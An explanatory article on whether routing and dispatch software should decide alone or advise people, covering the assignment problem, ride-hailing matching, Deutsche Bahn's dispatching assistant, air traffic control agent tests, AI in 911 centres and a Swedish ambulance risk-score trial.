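# Routing and dispatch software: should it replace human decision-makers or advise them?

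## What does routing software decide, and how much can be handed to it?

Dispatch means deciding which vehicle, crew or worker goes to which job, in what order and by what route. Each such choice, such as which ambulance to send to an address, is a dispatch decision. Taxi firms, couriers, ambulance services, police forces, railways and repair companies all make them. Before computers, dispatchers used a telephone, a radio and a physical record of the fleet, such as a rack of time-stamped cards or a board with a peg for each vehicle.

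Routing software computes dispatch decisions and either carries them out or only proposes them. Under full automation, its decisions take effect without a person's approval, while under decision support it proposes or ranks options and a person chooses. Other arrangements lie between these two, and an operator (the company or public service that runs the fleet) can use different arrangements for different decisions.

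### The chain of dispatch decisions

A request sets off a series of decisions, and each one takes the answer to the last as given.

A call-taker first records an address and a problem. Software then turns the address into map coordinates, often by estimating how far along the street the house number lies. An error at this stage affects every later step and can send the crew to the wrong street.

The next decision is priority, which covers how soon a job needs someone and whether it needs a visit at all. *Computer-Aided Dispatch System As A Decision Making Tool* (Lee and Larson, 1984), a survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists some findings from police work that make this decision more important than it may seem. Rapid response mattered for only about 10 to 15 percent of calls, and callers' satisfaction depended much more on how long they expected to wait than on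 their actual wait. So a trained call-taker could take some reports by telephone, or book a visit for the next day, instead of promising a car as soon as possible.

For the jobs that do need a visit, the dispatcher or the software picks a vehicle. The simplest method divides the map into zones and gives each zone a fixed order of stations to try. A more exact method measures the straight-line distance from each free vehicle to the address. Measuring the distance by road is better still, because a patrol car on the wrong carriageway of a motorway may be in sight of the crash but have to drive to the next exit and back to reach it.

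A vehicle with several jobs needs an order of stops and a route between them. The order hardly matters for an ambulance, which normally collects one patient at a time, but it is most of the routing problem for a parcel van.

Last, the plan has to change when the day doesn't go as planned. Lee and Larson describe a service in Rochester, New York, that carried passengers from door to door on request. Every 20 minutes, its computer reconsidered which vehicle should collect each waiting passenger. It also reconsidered the assignments of a single vehicle's waiting passengers whenever the driver made a stop out of sequence or ran more than 15 minutes late. It did not reassign passengers already on board.

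### Three vans and three jobs

Picking a vehicle looks like the easy link, since the obvious rule is to send the nearest free one. That rule can go wrong even in a tiny fleet. The mathematical name for the task is the assignment problem: given the cost of sending each vehicle to each job, find the pairing with the lowest total cost. As a formula:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij}=1 \text{ for each } i, \quad \sum_{i} x_{ij}=1 \text{ for each } j, \quad x_{ij}\ge 0$$

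Here $c_{ij}$ is the travel time, or another quantity to be minimized, for sending vehicle $i$ to job $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if that vehicle takes that job and 0 otherwise. The two conditions give every vehicle one job and every job one vehicle. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Assignment problem* presents a version that maximizes the total score instead. The formula allows half a van to be sent to each of two jobs, but a theorem of the mathematician George Dantzig guarantees that some best solution uses only whole numbers.

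Take three vans and three jobs, with these travel times in minutes:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van A | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Van B | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Van C | 10 | 15 | 8 |

A dispatcher who works down the list and sends the nearest free van each time gives job 1 to van A, which takes 4 minutes. Van A was also the right van for job 2, but it has gone, so van B makes the trip in 14. Van C takes job 3 in 8. The total is 26 minutes. Someone who looks at all three jobs together sends B to job 1, A to job 2 and C to job 3, for a total of 19. Job 1 waits two minutes longer and job 2 waits nine minutes less. (This assumes that the three jobs are on the list before any van leaves. If job 2 comes in later, only a revision of the Rochester kind can recover the saving.)

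Three vans and three jobs allow only six pairings, few enough to check by hand, but ten vans and ten jobs allow 3,628,800. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) gives a way to find the best pairing without trying each one. Kuhn named the method after two Hungarian mathematicians whose ideas it used. The table above can be solved in one round, though harder tables need more. The first step is to subtract the smallest number in each van's row from every entry in that row: 4 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C. The smallest number left in the column for job 2 is 1, so that is subtracted from the column too. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry from each row and each column, so these subtractions shorten every pairing by the same 19 minutes and leave their ranking unchanged. No entry is now below zero, so no pairing can take less than 19 minutes in the original table.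 The entries for B to job 1, A to job 2 and C to job 3 are all zero, so that pairing takes exactly 19 minutes and none can be shorter.

Which plan is better still depends on how much weight each job's wait gets. Suppose job 1 is so urgent that a minute's wait there matters five times as much as a minute elsewhere. The nearest-van plan then scores 42 and the 19-minute plan scores 43, so the simple rule gives the better plan. The factor of five comes from the priority step and whoever wrote its rules, not from any calculation.

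Once a vehicle makes several stops, a table like this no longer describes the problem, because the time and distance to each stop depend on which stop came before it. The larger task, called the vehicle routing problem, is to find a set of routes, one for each vehicle, that serves every customer at the lowest total cost within limits such as load and working hours. In *The Truck Dispatching Problem*, Dantzig and Ramser (1959) set it out for petrol trucks that had to meet the demand of every service station from a bulk terminal over the fewest total miles. Their procedure gave a near-optimal answer and could be carried out by hand or by computer.

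Near-optimal routes are still the usual standard because the vehicle routing problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best routes in every large case. Software relies on heuristics, which find good routes without proving they are the best. Some of the strongest heuristics come within 1 percent of the optimum on problems with hundreds or thousands of stops. ROVER, a package that the chemical company DuPont used in the early 1980s, first assigned customers to trucks using a simple estimate of how much each customer would add to the cost, then looked for a short route through each truck's customers.

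A harder problem for a commercial dispatcher may be that the aims conflict. Brown, Ellis and colleagues, writing about the oil company Mobil's tank trucks, list the decisions behind a day's deliveries: which terminal supplies each order, which truck carries it, how to adjust the quantities to fit the truck's compartments, and in what order to deliver. The dispatchers had to keep costs down, share the work evenly among the company's trucks, load each truck to its legal maximum and maintain customer service. A program can minimise a weighted sum of these aims, but somebody has to set the weights, and if they are set badly, the route it finds will be bad too.

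### The blocked gate

In another version of the three-van example, every minute counts the same, but a gate is shut on the road that van B needs for job 1. The detour turns a 6-minute trip into a 20-minute one. A driver has told the dispatcher, but the software's table still lists the trip as 6 minutes.

Private information means facts like this one, which are relevant to a decision and which the person has but the software lacks. If the vans follow the software's plan, the real total is 33 minutes. The dispatcher can override the software, meaning replace its decision with another. The natural fix is to swap vans A and B, which brings the total down to 26 minutes. But if the dispatcher enters the new travel time in the table and reruns the calculation, the best plan sends A to job 2, B to job 3 and C to job 1, for a total of 24 minutes. Van C changes jobs even though the gate is nowhere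 near its road, and a person adjusting the plan by eye tends to miss this kind of knock-on change.

Not every such fact justifies an override. The original plan remains the best one unless the detour adds more than five minutes. With a three-minute delay, it takes 22 minutes, and a dispatcher who swaps the vans makes things worse even though their information is accurate.

Complementarity means that a person with software does better than either would alone, and the gate is a small example. The software alone gets 33 minutes, and a dispatcher who knows about the gate and sends the nearest van each time gets 26. Together they get 24, but only because the dispatcher could enter the fact about the gate into the system. If the screen had only "accept" and "reject" buttons, the dispatcher would have had to do the repair by hand.

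### Early computer-aided dispatch

Computer-aided dispatch (CAD) systems log requests, track vehicles and pass messages to crews, and some also suggest or choose who goes. Lee and Larson distinguish between two kinds of automation, both called CAD. The first automates the paperwork around a decision, such as taking calls, keeping records and producing reports. The second automates the dispatching itself, with an algorithm that helps dispatchers choose. They expected larger benefits from automating the dispatching.

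By 1984, more than 80 police computer-aided dispatch (CAD) systems were running or on the way in the United States. They checked addresses, sorted files and organised backlogs, but according to Lee and Larson, they did not help call-takers or dispatchers make decisions.

Rochester went much further. When a passenger called, the computer tried every way of fitting the new pickup and drop-off into every available vehicle's route. It then chose the option with the lowest combined score for the new passenger's inconvenience, the extra inconvenience to earlier passengers and the vehicle time used. Waits became shorter and the service more reliable. But human dispatchers seem to have given passengers who wanted immediate service more consistent ride times, and the trial left it unclear whether the computer raised productivity enough to pay for itself. Breakdowns and changes in operating policy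 made it hard to compare the service before and after.

Private companies tended to keep a person in charge of the result. Air Products, a supplier of industrial gases, ran ROVER daily on problems with around half a million variables, and each run took one to five minutes. Its schedulers could then change the schedule as they liked. Lee and Larson thought this particularly important because it let the schedulers respond to surprises and use what they had learned on the job. The Southern Railway gave its dispatchers a program that worked out where trains going in opposite directions on a single track should pass each other. In simulation, the program cut delays by 34 percent. After two years in service on part of one division, the reported cut was a little over 15 percent, worth $316,000 a year.

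The savings these companies reported are encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much came from the software and how much from the people using it. DuPont is the clearest case. It estimated that its delivery costs fell by about 15 percent, but the exercise included a review of where to keep its trucks, and drivers pointed out problems with the proposed routes before the company settled on them. Nobody measured how much ROVER's routes would have saved without the drivers' corrections, or how much the drivers and managers would have saved on their own.

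### Between advice and full automation

Engineers who built underwater robots faced the same question of who should decide. A vehicle with cameras and mechanical arms is difficult to steer movement by movement in murky water over a slow, noisy communication link. It helps if an onboard computer can handle short stretches of work alone while a person watches and steps in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described the possible divisions of labour as a ten-step scale from full human control to full computer control. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. They did not intend the scale as guidance for designers.

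Five arrangements cover most of what the scale means for dispatch. With the three vans they look like this:

| Arrangement | What the software does | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Listing options | Shows several pairings with their totals | No van leaves |
| Recommending one | Shows the 19-minute plan and leaves the dispatcher to send the vans | No van leaves |
| Acting after approval | Shows the plan and sends all three vans on one click | No van leaves |
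| Acting unless vetoed | Announces the plan and sends the vans after 30 seconds | The vans leave |
| Acting alone | Sends the vans at once | The vans leave |

The last column matters most in a busy control room. When the software lists options, recommends one or waits for approval, which are all forms of decision support, a distracted dispatcher causes a delay. Under a veto arrangement, the software's decision takes effect unless a person stops it within a set time, so the plan goes ahead if the dispatcher is distracted. If the dispatcher's telephone calls usually last longer than 30 seconds, a veto arrangement is full automation in practice.

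An operator can also use different arrangements for different cases. In selective automation, the software decides some cases alone, usually those where its confidence is high, and passes the rest to a person. The operator can calculate where to set the cutoff.

The scale's weakness is that it describes a whole job with one number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the job into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In dispatch, acquiring information means collecting vehicle positions and callers' addresses, and analysing it includes estimating travel times or the urgency of a call. Selecting a decision means choosing the vehicle, and carrying it out means sending the message to the crew. The police systems of 1984 automated much of the first function but almost none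 of the choice of car, so no single level describes them well. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and can give operators new coordination work.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* similarly divides the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. It reports the argument that intermediate levels of automation keep people involved, so they maintain their situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on) and perform better when they have to step in.

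Shneiderman (2020) argues that automation and human control belong on separate axes, rather than on a single scale where more of one means less of the other, and that designers should aim for a high degree of both. Air Products had something like this in the early 1980s, when a computer produced the entire schedule in minutes and a scheduler could change any of it. I expect this combination to be harder to achieve in an ambulance control room, where dispatchers may not have time to review the plan.

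A dispatch centre can therefore automate one link of the chain and leave the next to people. In an ambulance service, for example, software could find the caller's location without anyone checking it, while a call-taker sets the priority with the help of scripted questions. The software could then recommend an ambulance, but a dispatcher would decide which one to send. The crew could follow their navigation system or their own knowledge of the streets. Whether dispatch is automated therefore has to be asked separately about each link, and about each function within a link.

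Each automated link also needs a fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that take over when the software fails. This need grows as dispatchers use the software more, because those who have always had a live map of their vehicles will work slowly when it disappears and they have to radio every crew for its position.

When a person keeps the choice, the result depends on how they treat the software's advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice, or the absence of an alarm, without enough checking. A dispatcher with this bias sends van B to the locked gate. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A dispatcher with this aversion sends the nearest van every morning, even when every road is open. Operators often track the compliance rate, which is the share of recommendations that people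 follow, whether or not the recommendations are right. This rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a dispatcher who accepts 95 plans out of 100 may have checked all of them or none.

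## Where does software already decide alone, and where do people still choose?

In late 2026, ride-hailing companies let software match drivers with riders without a dispatcher. At Deutsche Bahn, in air traffic control and in American 911 centres, people still make most comparable decisions. But a ride-hailing driver can refuse the software's choice, and some emergency call centres let software handle certain callers alone.

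### Ride-hailing and food delivery

Uber's *Matching riders with drivers* explains that the company used to match each rider immediately with the closest available driver, which left some other riders with long waits. Its software now waits a few seconds after a request so it can compare several riders and drivers at once.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe the same approach in more detail at Lyft, Uber's American rival, where nearly all of them have worked. Every few seconds, the software goes through a cycle:

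1. It collects every request that has no driver yet and every available driver.
2. It discards pairings that aren't worth considering, to keep the problem small enough to solve in time.
3. It gives each remaining pairing a score.
4. It finds the set of pairings with the highest total score, for example by the Hungarian method.
5. The app offers each trip to the chosen driver.
6. Requests that still have no driver go into the next batch.

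The fourth step is the three-van problem with two changes. The software looks for the highest total score instead of the shortest total time, and each driver takes at most one rider instead of exactly one. The software can therefore leave a request unmatched and try again a few seconds later.

Azagirre and colleagues give an example with two drivers and two riders, in which considering both requests together cuts the total pickup time from 12 minutes to 8. The example slightly overstates the benefit, because the second request comes a minute after the first and a batch lasts only seconds, so the two would fall in different batches. Lyft can recover some of the lost savings by reassigning a driver who is already on the way to a pickup.

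Sending the nearest driver does the most harm when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver may then be far away, and the long drive to the pickup keeps that driver from serving anyone else, which makes drivers even scarcer. Researchers call this a wild goose chase. A platform can escape it by waiting for a better match or turning down some requests.

The scores decide what counts as a better match. Since 2021, Lyft has set them with reinforcement learning, a method in which software adjusts its estimates according to the results of its own decisions. The software estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours, and it scores a trip by how much the trip would add to that:

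$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

In this formula, $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ is the chance of a cancellation and $d$ is the length of the trip. $V(s)$ is the driver's expected earnings from the current place and time, and $V(s')$ is the same figure for the destination. The factor $\gamma$ makes later earnings count for slightly less.

Leaving out cancellations and the discount, suppose a driver in the city centre can expect to earn 100 dollars. A 25-dollar trip to a suburb where the driver could expect 80 dollars scores 25 + 80 − 100 = 5. A 15-dollar trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where the driver could expect 105 dollars, scores 15 + 105 − 100 = 20. The software ranks the airport trip higher despite its lower fare, and a driver who looked only at the fare would not see why.

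Lyft tested these scores by switching whole regions back and forth between the old method and the new one, because if it had applied the scores to half its riders, both halves would have drawn on the same drivers. It reversed the pattern in the second week so that each method got the same hours. Most effects took two or three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours. Under the new method, riders found no driver available 13 percent less often and cancelled 3 percent less often. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

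That is a careful test, but it compares two automatic methods, neither of which included a dispatcher, so it can't show how a person would have handled the same requests. Testing the software against a person would be almost pointless at this volume. Lyft handles thousands of requests a minute, and at ten seconds each, even one thousand a minute would keep about 170 dispatchers constantly busy. Splitting a region's batch among them would also lose much of the benefit of considering the whole batch at once.

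Lyft's engineers still choose what the scores should reward and which pairings to leave out. An early version of the new method recommended a fair number of poor matches because it ignored some complications of the market. The engineers also decided against deep learning, which uses large neural networks, because they thought it too opaque to run such a critical part of the business in real time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes another ride-hailing algorithm in commercial use that follows the same basic cycle of collecting requests and drivers over a short interval and then matching them.

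Drivers can refuse a match. Uber offers some trips, called exclusive requests, to one driver or courier at a time, and if that person declines, the request passes to someone else. Uber tracks the percentage of exclusive requests each worker accepts, and workers must keep this acceptance rate up to get the higher reward levels of Uber Pro or Uber Eats Pro. The rate covers the last 100 requests, so in Uber's example, a driver at 85 percent who declines one trip drops to 84. An undated Uber post about the app's "No Thanks" button promised that declining would not affect the acceptance rate for incentives, so the terms seem to have varied with time or place.

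DiDi, in *Why do I need to maintain a high Acceptance Rate (AR)?*, applies a similar rule. Letting an offer run out counts against the driver in the same way as declining it, and the company watches for drivers who do either too often in one day. It advises those who can't keep accepting trips to go offline. (What the law requires of platforms that manage workers this way is a separate matter.)

A driver's acceptance rate measures compliance with the software's assignments, and drivers are rewarded for keeping it high. A refusal counts the same whether the road is flooded or the driver wants a better fare. A driver who knows about the flood can turn down one trip, but the refusal doesn't add the closure to the travel times used for the next batch of trips.

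Food delivery couriers can also refuse the orders they are offered, and Uber's acceptance rate applies to them as well as to drivers. Timing is harder in food delivery because couriers have to wait if they reach the restaurant too early and deliver the meal cold if they get there too late.

### Freight and field service

It is hard to tell how much freight companies and repair firms let software decide alone. Vendors advertise AI agents that phone hauliers, book loads and move technicians' appointments, but sales material is weak evidence of what the agents do without human approval. An agent decides alone only if it commits a truck or technician to a job before a person reviews the assignment. An agent that asks a driver for an arrival time is only collecting information, and one that drafts a booking for a clerk to send is supporting the clerk's decision.

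An operator could show how much its software decides alone by publishing the share of jobs the software assigned without approval and how often staff later changed those assignments. Counts of "tasks handled by AI" don't show this because they mix telephone calls with bookings. In the older cases that the operators themselves described, such as Air Products, the computer wrote the schedule and a person made the final decision.

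### Trains in conflict

Deutsche Bahn has software that works out a complete plan for a stretch of railway in a minute, but people still decide whether to use it. At its infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, train dispatchers watch long corridors or whole networks and decide which train should go first, while signal setters control a smaller area and carry out the safety-related work there. Earlier software detected conflicts between trains, but dispatchers resolved them from experience.

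*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot system that also proposes what to do when two trains need the same section of track, a train deviates from its timetable or a closure blocks a train's path.

The system first takes a snapshot of the area's tracks and signals, any closures, the timetable, the trains' reported positions and the routes already set for them. It then lists the possible routes and speed profiles (patterns of braking and accelerating) for each train. The number of profiles grows quickly because a train must be able to stop at every main signal and start again. In Zieger and Richta's example, one stretch between two signals produces ten profiles.

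An optimiser then chooses a route, a speed profile and a place in the running order for every train to minimise the total delay at customer stops, taking account of the trains' priorities. Because it plans all the trains together, its solution contains no follow-on conflicts inside the area, whereas a dispatcher who fixes one conflict at a time may cause another.

The optimiser has 60 seconds, which is often too short to find the best plan and prove it is the best. The system therefore measures the gap between each plan's delay and the lowest delay that could still be possible, and discards any plan with a gap above 10 percent. If a plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay, and the optimiser has proved that no plan can have less than 92, the gap is 8 percent. The system checks the remaining plans against the latest train positions, since the trains have kept moving during the calculation, and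 turns them into recommendations to change the trains' order, track or line.

DB InfraGO chose this method partly for legal reasons. It must not favour one train company over another, and Zieger and Richta argue that a machine-learning system would make it hard to explain why a particular train had to wait. They use machine learning to suggest speed profiles that might shorten the search, but the optimiser does not have to use them.

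The pilot covered six areas in 2025, with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. Two carried only urban trains, and the other four mixed urban, local, long-distance and freight traffic. To act on a recommendation, a dispatcher had to read it in a separate window, find the trains on the main control system, decide whether it made sense and then telephone the signal setter.

This form of decision support was laborious. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers left recommendations unused especially when they were under stress and had many conflicts to resolve, which is when the assistant was supposed to help. A low compliance rate in this pilot would therefore be a poor measure of the advice's quality.

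DB InfraGO plans to put the recommendations into a new central control system. The dispatcher would click to accept or reject each one. An accepted recommendation would go to the signal setter for a second decision, and the two would need to talk only if they disagreed. The plan depends on the new system going live. Zieger and Richta mention positive and critical feedback from the pilot but give no figure for the delay it saved.

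Dispatchers will still know some things the software doesn't. The software doesn't consider cases where two journeys share a train or a crew, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher who knows that the driver of a late train is due to drive another has a good reason to reject the plan that looks best on the screen.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get less advice than Deutsche Bahn's dispatchers. Their tools predict flight paths and warn of possible conflicts. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and they name ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, as the closest.

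The team, from the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, wanted to know how software would do in the exams that human trainees take. "Human-in-the-loop" here refers to the human examiners, and nobody approved the agents' instructions during the test.

New trainees at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt the course's exercises in a simulator to test software agents. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises but, like trainees, could not see the exam exercises in advance. Each agent then controlled air traffic for three half-hour sessions. An instructor watched, wrote a report and scored four skills on a four-point scale. A separate assessor read the reports and graded each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must get a satisfactory grade in all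 four skills to pass. The team left out radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake.

One of the two agents tested, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets the safety requirements. After the first round, the developers revised Hawk and entered it again.

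| Agent and date | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and the assessor noted that both agents had kept them apart. The safety grades also reflect a stricter rule taught to trainees, which is to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks again. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through the path of another, a controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and let it continue once the paths have crossed. Clearing the whole climb at once, on a prediction that the other aircraft will be gone in time, usually works too, but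 it depends on the wind and on how quickly the pilot responds. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation in this stricter sense, and one unsafe clearance.

The grades depend partly on judgement, so the team also checked whether instructors agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. That is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree about a borderline grade. They were as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

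Hawk's progress in seven months is impressive for a system built from hand-written rules, but this was the basic course, which leaves out much of a working controller's job. Neither agent was a learning system or a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest AI models of late 2026 would do in the same exam.

### Emergency calls

American 911 centres are adopting AI quickly, mostly at the start of the dispatch chain. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which found that 42 percent of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The share with a working system must be lower, because that figure includes centres that are only evaluating it. Respondents wanted to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that AI would never replace human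 public safety workers, though they have a stake in that question.

Software has begun to talk to the public by itself on non-emergency calls. In August 2026, Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that Westcomm Regional Dispatch would introduce a multilingual system in phases. Police in Colorado Springs launched an AI agent for such calls in September, according to Smith's *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls* (2026). In October, Boulder followed with plans for an agent called Ashley, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). The usual reason is a shortage of staff. In Hanna's *Santa Maria police will use AI for non-emergency calls* (2026), the police chief of Santa Maria, California, admitted that the technology could make mistakes but said that it would not replace dispatchers.

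New Orleans lets software answer some 911 calls. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* gives the rules as the agency in charge explained them. The software can answer only when every call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It then determines whether the call is about that crash. If so, it can give information or an update. Otherwise, it transfers the caller to a person. The agency had used the system for about two years by August 2026.

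This automation is selective, and its conditions are sensible. A crash on a busy road brings a burst of calls about the same event, which can delay someone calling about a different emergency. It would be dangerous to treat a second crash nearby as a duplicate of the first. A caller may also have something new to report about the known crash, such as a fire. But without the software, these callers would have to wait for a free call-taker.

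Official descriptions can obscure how much software decides alone. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes AI in these centres as a decision-support tool. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, uses the same term in a fact sheet that also mentions "automating initial detection and triage". If software decides that a call is not urgent and no person checks, that step is fully automated, even if a dispatcher later chooses every car.

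### Why the line falls where it does

Volume explains much of why software decides alone in some settings and people still choose in others. The busiest area in Deutsche Bahn's pilot has 2,200 train journeys a day, or about three every two minutes, and many of those trains need no intervention, so a person can consider each conflict. Nobody could do that for Lyft's requests, and if a platform required a dispatcher's approval, the dispatcher would end up accepting requests without considering them.

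Time pressure is a poorer guide to whether software decides alone. Lyft's software has only seconds to match a rider with a driver, which rules out human review, but air traffic controllers also work under time pressure and still make every decision themselves. On the railway, lack of time led people to ignore the software's advice and use their own judgement.

People stay in charge of high-stakes decisions partly because software that makes them is hard to test. A poor match in ride-hailing delays someone by a few minutes, and such mistakes are frequent, so Lyft could switch its new method on and off for a month and compare the results. Mid-air collisions are too rare and too dangerous for that kind of test. Ninety minutes of simulated traffic without a loss of separation is very little evidence about an event that should almost never happen, so the examiners looked at how Hawk kept aircraft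 apart as well as whether it did.

Current practice is weak evidence about whether software should decide or advise, because the choice partly reflects the equipment each company happened to have. Lyft built its business around an app, so the software's choice reaches the driver directly. Deutsche Bahn's dispatchers had to use the telephone because the assistant was not yet connected to the control system.

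It also matters who is harmed by an error and whether anyone notices. A ride-hailing company can accept occasional bad matches if the average improves, since the harm falls on a rider who waits or a driver who makes a long trip to the pickup. DB InfraGO has to answer to train companies that can see when their trains are held back, and it chose a method whose results it could defend. If software misinterprets a 911 call, the caller may never find out why help came late.

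Those errors may also fall on some callers more than others. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) later reported that a 2019 memo had warned that such software could introduce bias based on accent, disability or race, and that the department had not addressed the warning when it began using the system on live calls in 2023. A low average error rate across all callers would not rule out such bias, so the department would have to measure errors separately for the groups the memo named. Experts have called for it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.

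## What happened when ambulance dispatchers were given machine advice?

In a Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw a risk score sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient somewhat more often than dispatchers who didn't. In a Danish trial, alerts about cardiac arrests made no clear difference, even though the software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did. These seem to be the only recent randomised trials of AI advice in ambulance dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) searched for studies of AI in this work from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, of which only these two were randomised.

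Eleven of the 18 studies built a model and tested it on past records, but none of the eleven used independent data from elsewhere. Even a good test on past records measures only the quality of the software's answers, not whether dispatchers would follow them or would have reached the same answers on their own. A model can also be more accurate overall and still make more of the errors that matter most. Lee and colleagues cite a Singapore model by Wang and colleagues that put 60.8 percent of patients in the right urgency class, compared with 47.6 percent for call-centre specialists. But the model also underrated the urgency of slightly more patients, 8.1 percent compared with 6.7 percent.

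### Choosing between waiting patients

Low-priority patients in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions of central Sweden, sometimes wait in a queue for an ambulance. The regions have 32 ambulances at peak hours for about half a million people, and dispatchers usually keep one free for the next life-threatening call. When an ambulance becomes available and two or more patients are waiting, a dispatcher has to decide who gets it.

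Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a risk score for choosing which waiting patient to send an ambulance to. Their trial, MADLAD, ran from February 2021 to December 2024. When several patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on the screen and pressed a button. The system scored every patient and then, at random, either marked the one with the highest score or showed nothing. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and could send the ambulance to any of the patients.

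The score came from a machine-learning model that the team had trained on earlier calls. Most of its 2,367 inputs were words and word pairs from the notes typed during calls, and most of the rest were answers to the scripted questions that nurses ask. The model estimated the probabilities of four events, and the score combined them with different weights:

$$R = 4p_1 + 2p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the ambulance crew finds something abnormal in the patient's airway, breathing, circulation or consciousness; $p_2$, that the crew drives to hospital with lights and sirens; $p_3$, that the crew gives treatment or alerts the hospital; and $p_4$, that a hospital admits the patient within 72 hours or the patient dies within 30 days.

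Suppose these probabilities are 30, 10, 50 and 40 percent for one patient and 15, 10, 60 and 80 percent for another. In percentage points, the first patient scores 4 × 30 + 2 × 10 + 50 + 40 = 230 and the second scores 4 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 60 + 80 = 220. The system marks the first patient, although the second is twice as likely to need a hospital bed or die. A dispatcher who thought hospital admission mattered more than the crew's first findings could reasonably disagree with the mark.

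Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a widely used measure of how ill a patient is. It combines vital signs such as pulse and temperature, which the crew took on arrival without knowing which group the patient was in. A choice counted as right if the patient who got the first ambulance had the highest NEWS in the queue or tied for it. The team had weighted the risk score to behave like NEWS but had not trained the model to predict NEWS.

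The trial analysed 1,245 queues with 2,764 patients. The table also includes a simulated result for random choice and two estimates of what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the model more often.

| Who chooses | Right choices | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% | Simulation |
| Dispatcher without advice | 62.5% | Trial result |
| Dispatcher with advice | 68.3% | Trial result |
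| Model in confident cases, dispatcher with advice in the rest | 71.8% | Later estimate |
| Model every time | 72.2% | Later estimate |

Advice raised the share of right choices by 5.8 points, or about one more right choice in every 17 queues. Dispatchers without advice did only 6.8 points better than chance. Random choice scores above 50 percent because ties count as right. Spangler and colleagues suggest that urgency may be hard to judge by telephone, or that NEWS may miss part of what makes someone need an ambulance. A separate comparison at the larger site, which measured urgency by the four events the model predicts rather than by NEWS, showed a similar improvement, from 63.0 to 69.6 percent.

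Dispatchers with advice also decided faster, taking a median of 96 seconds between pressing the button and sending the ambulance, against 202 seconds without advice. The team had not planned this comparison, and it is unclear whether the faster decisions were better. The advice may have resolved real doubts, or it may have shortened the conversation with the nurses.

### How strong is the Swedish result?

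The improvement was barely statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.047 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The odds of a right choice were 1.28 times as high with advice, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. About one in eight patients had vital signs missing from the ambulance record. Hospital records filled most of the gaps, and the team estimated the remaining values with a procedure that uses random numbers. Spangler and colleagues report that changing that procedure's starting number can change whether the result is significant. The trial is therefore only tentative evidence that advice helps, and it would still be if the p-value had been 0.06.

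The trial was also smaller than planned. The team had aimed for 1,500 queues but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. It also excluded a further 250 queues because at least one patient in each declined to take part when told about the research afterwards.

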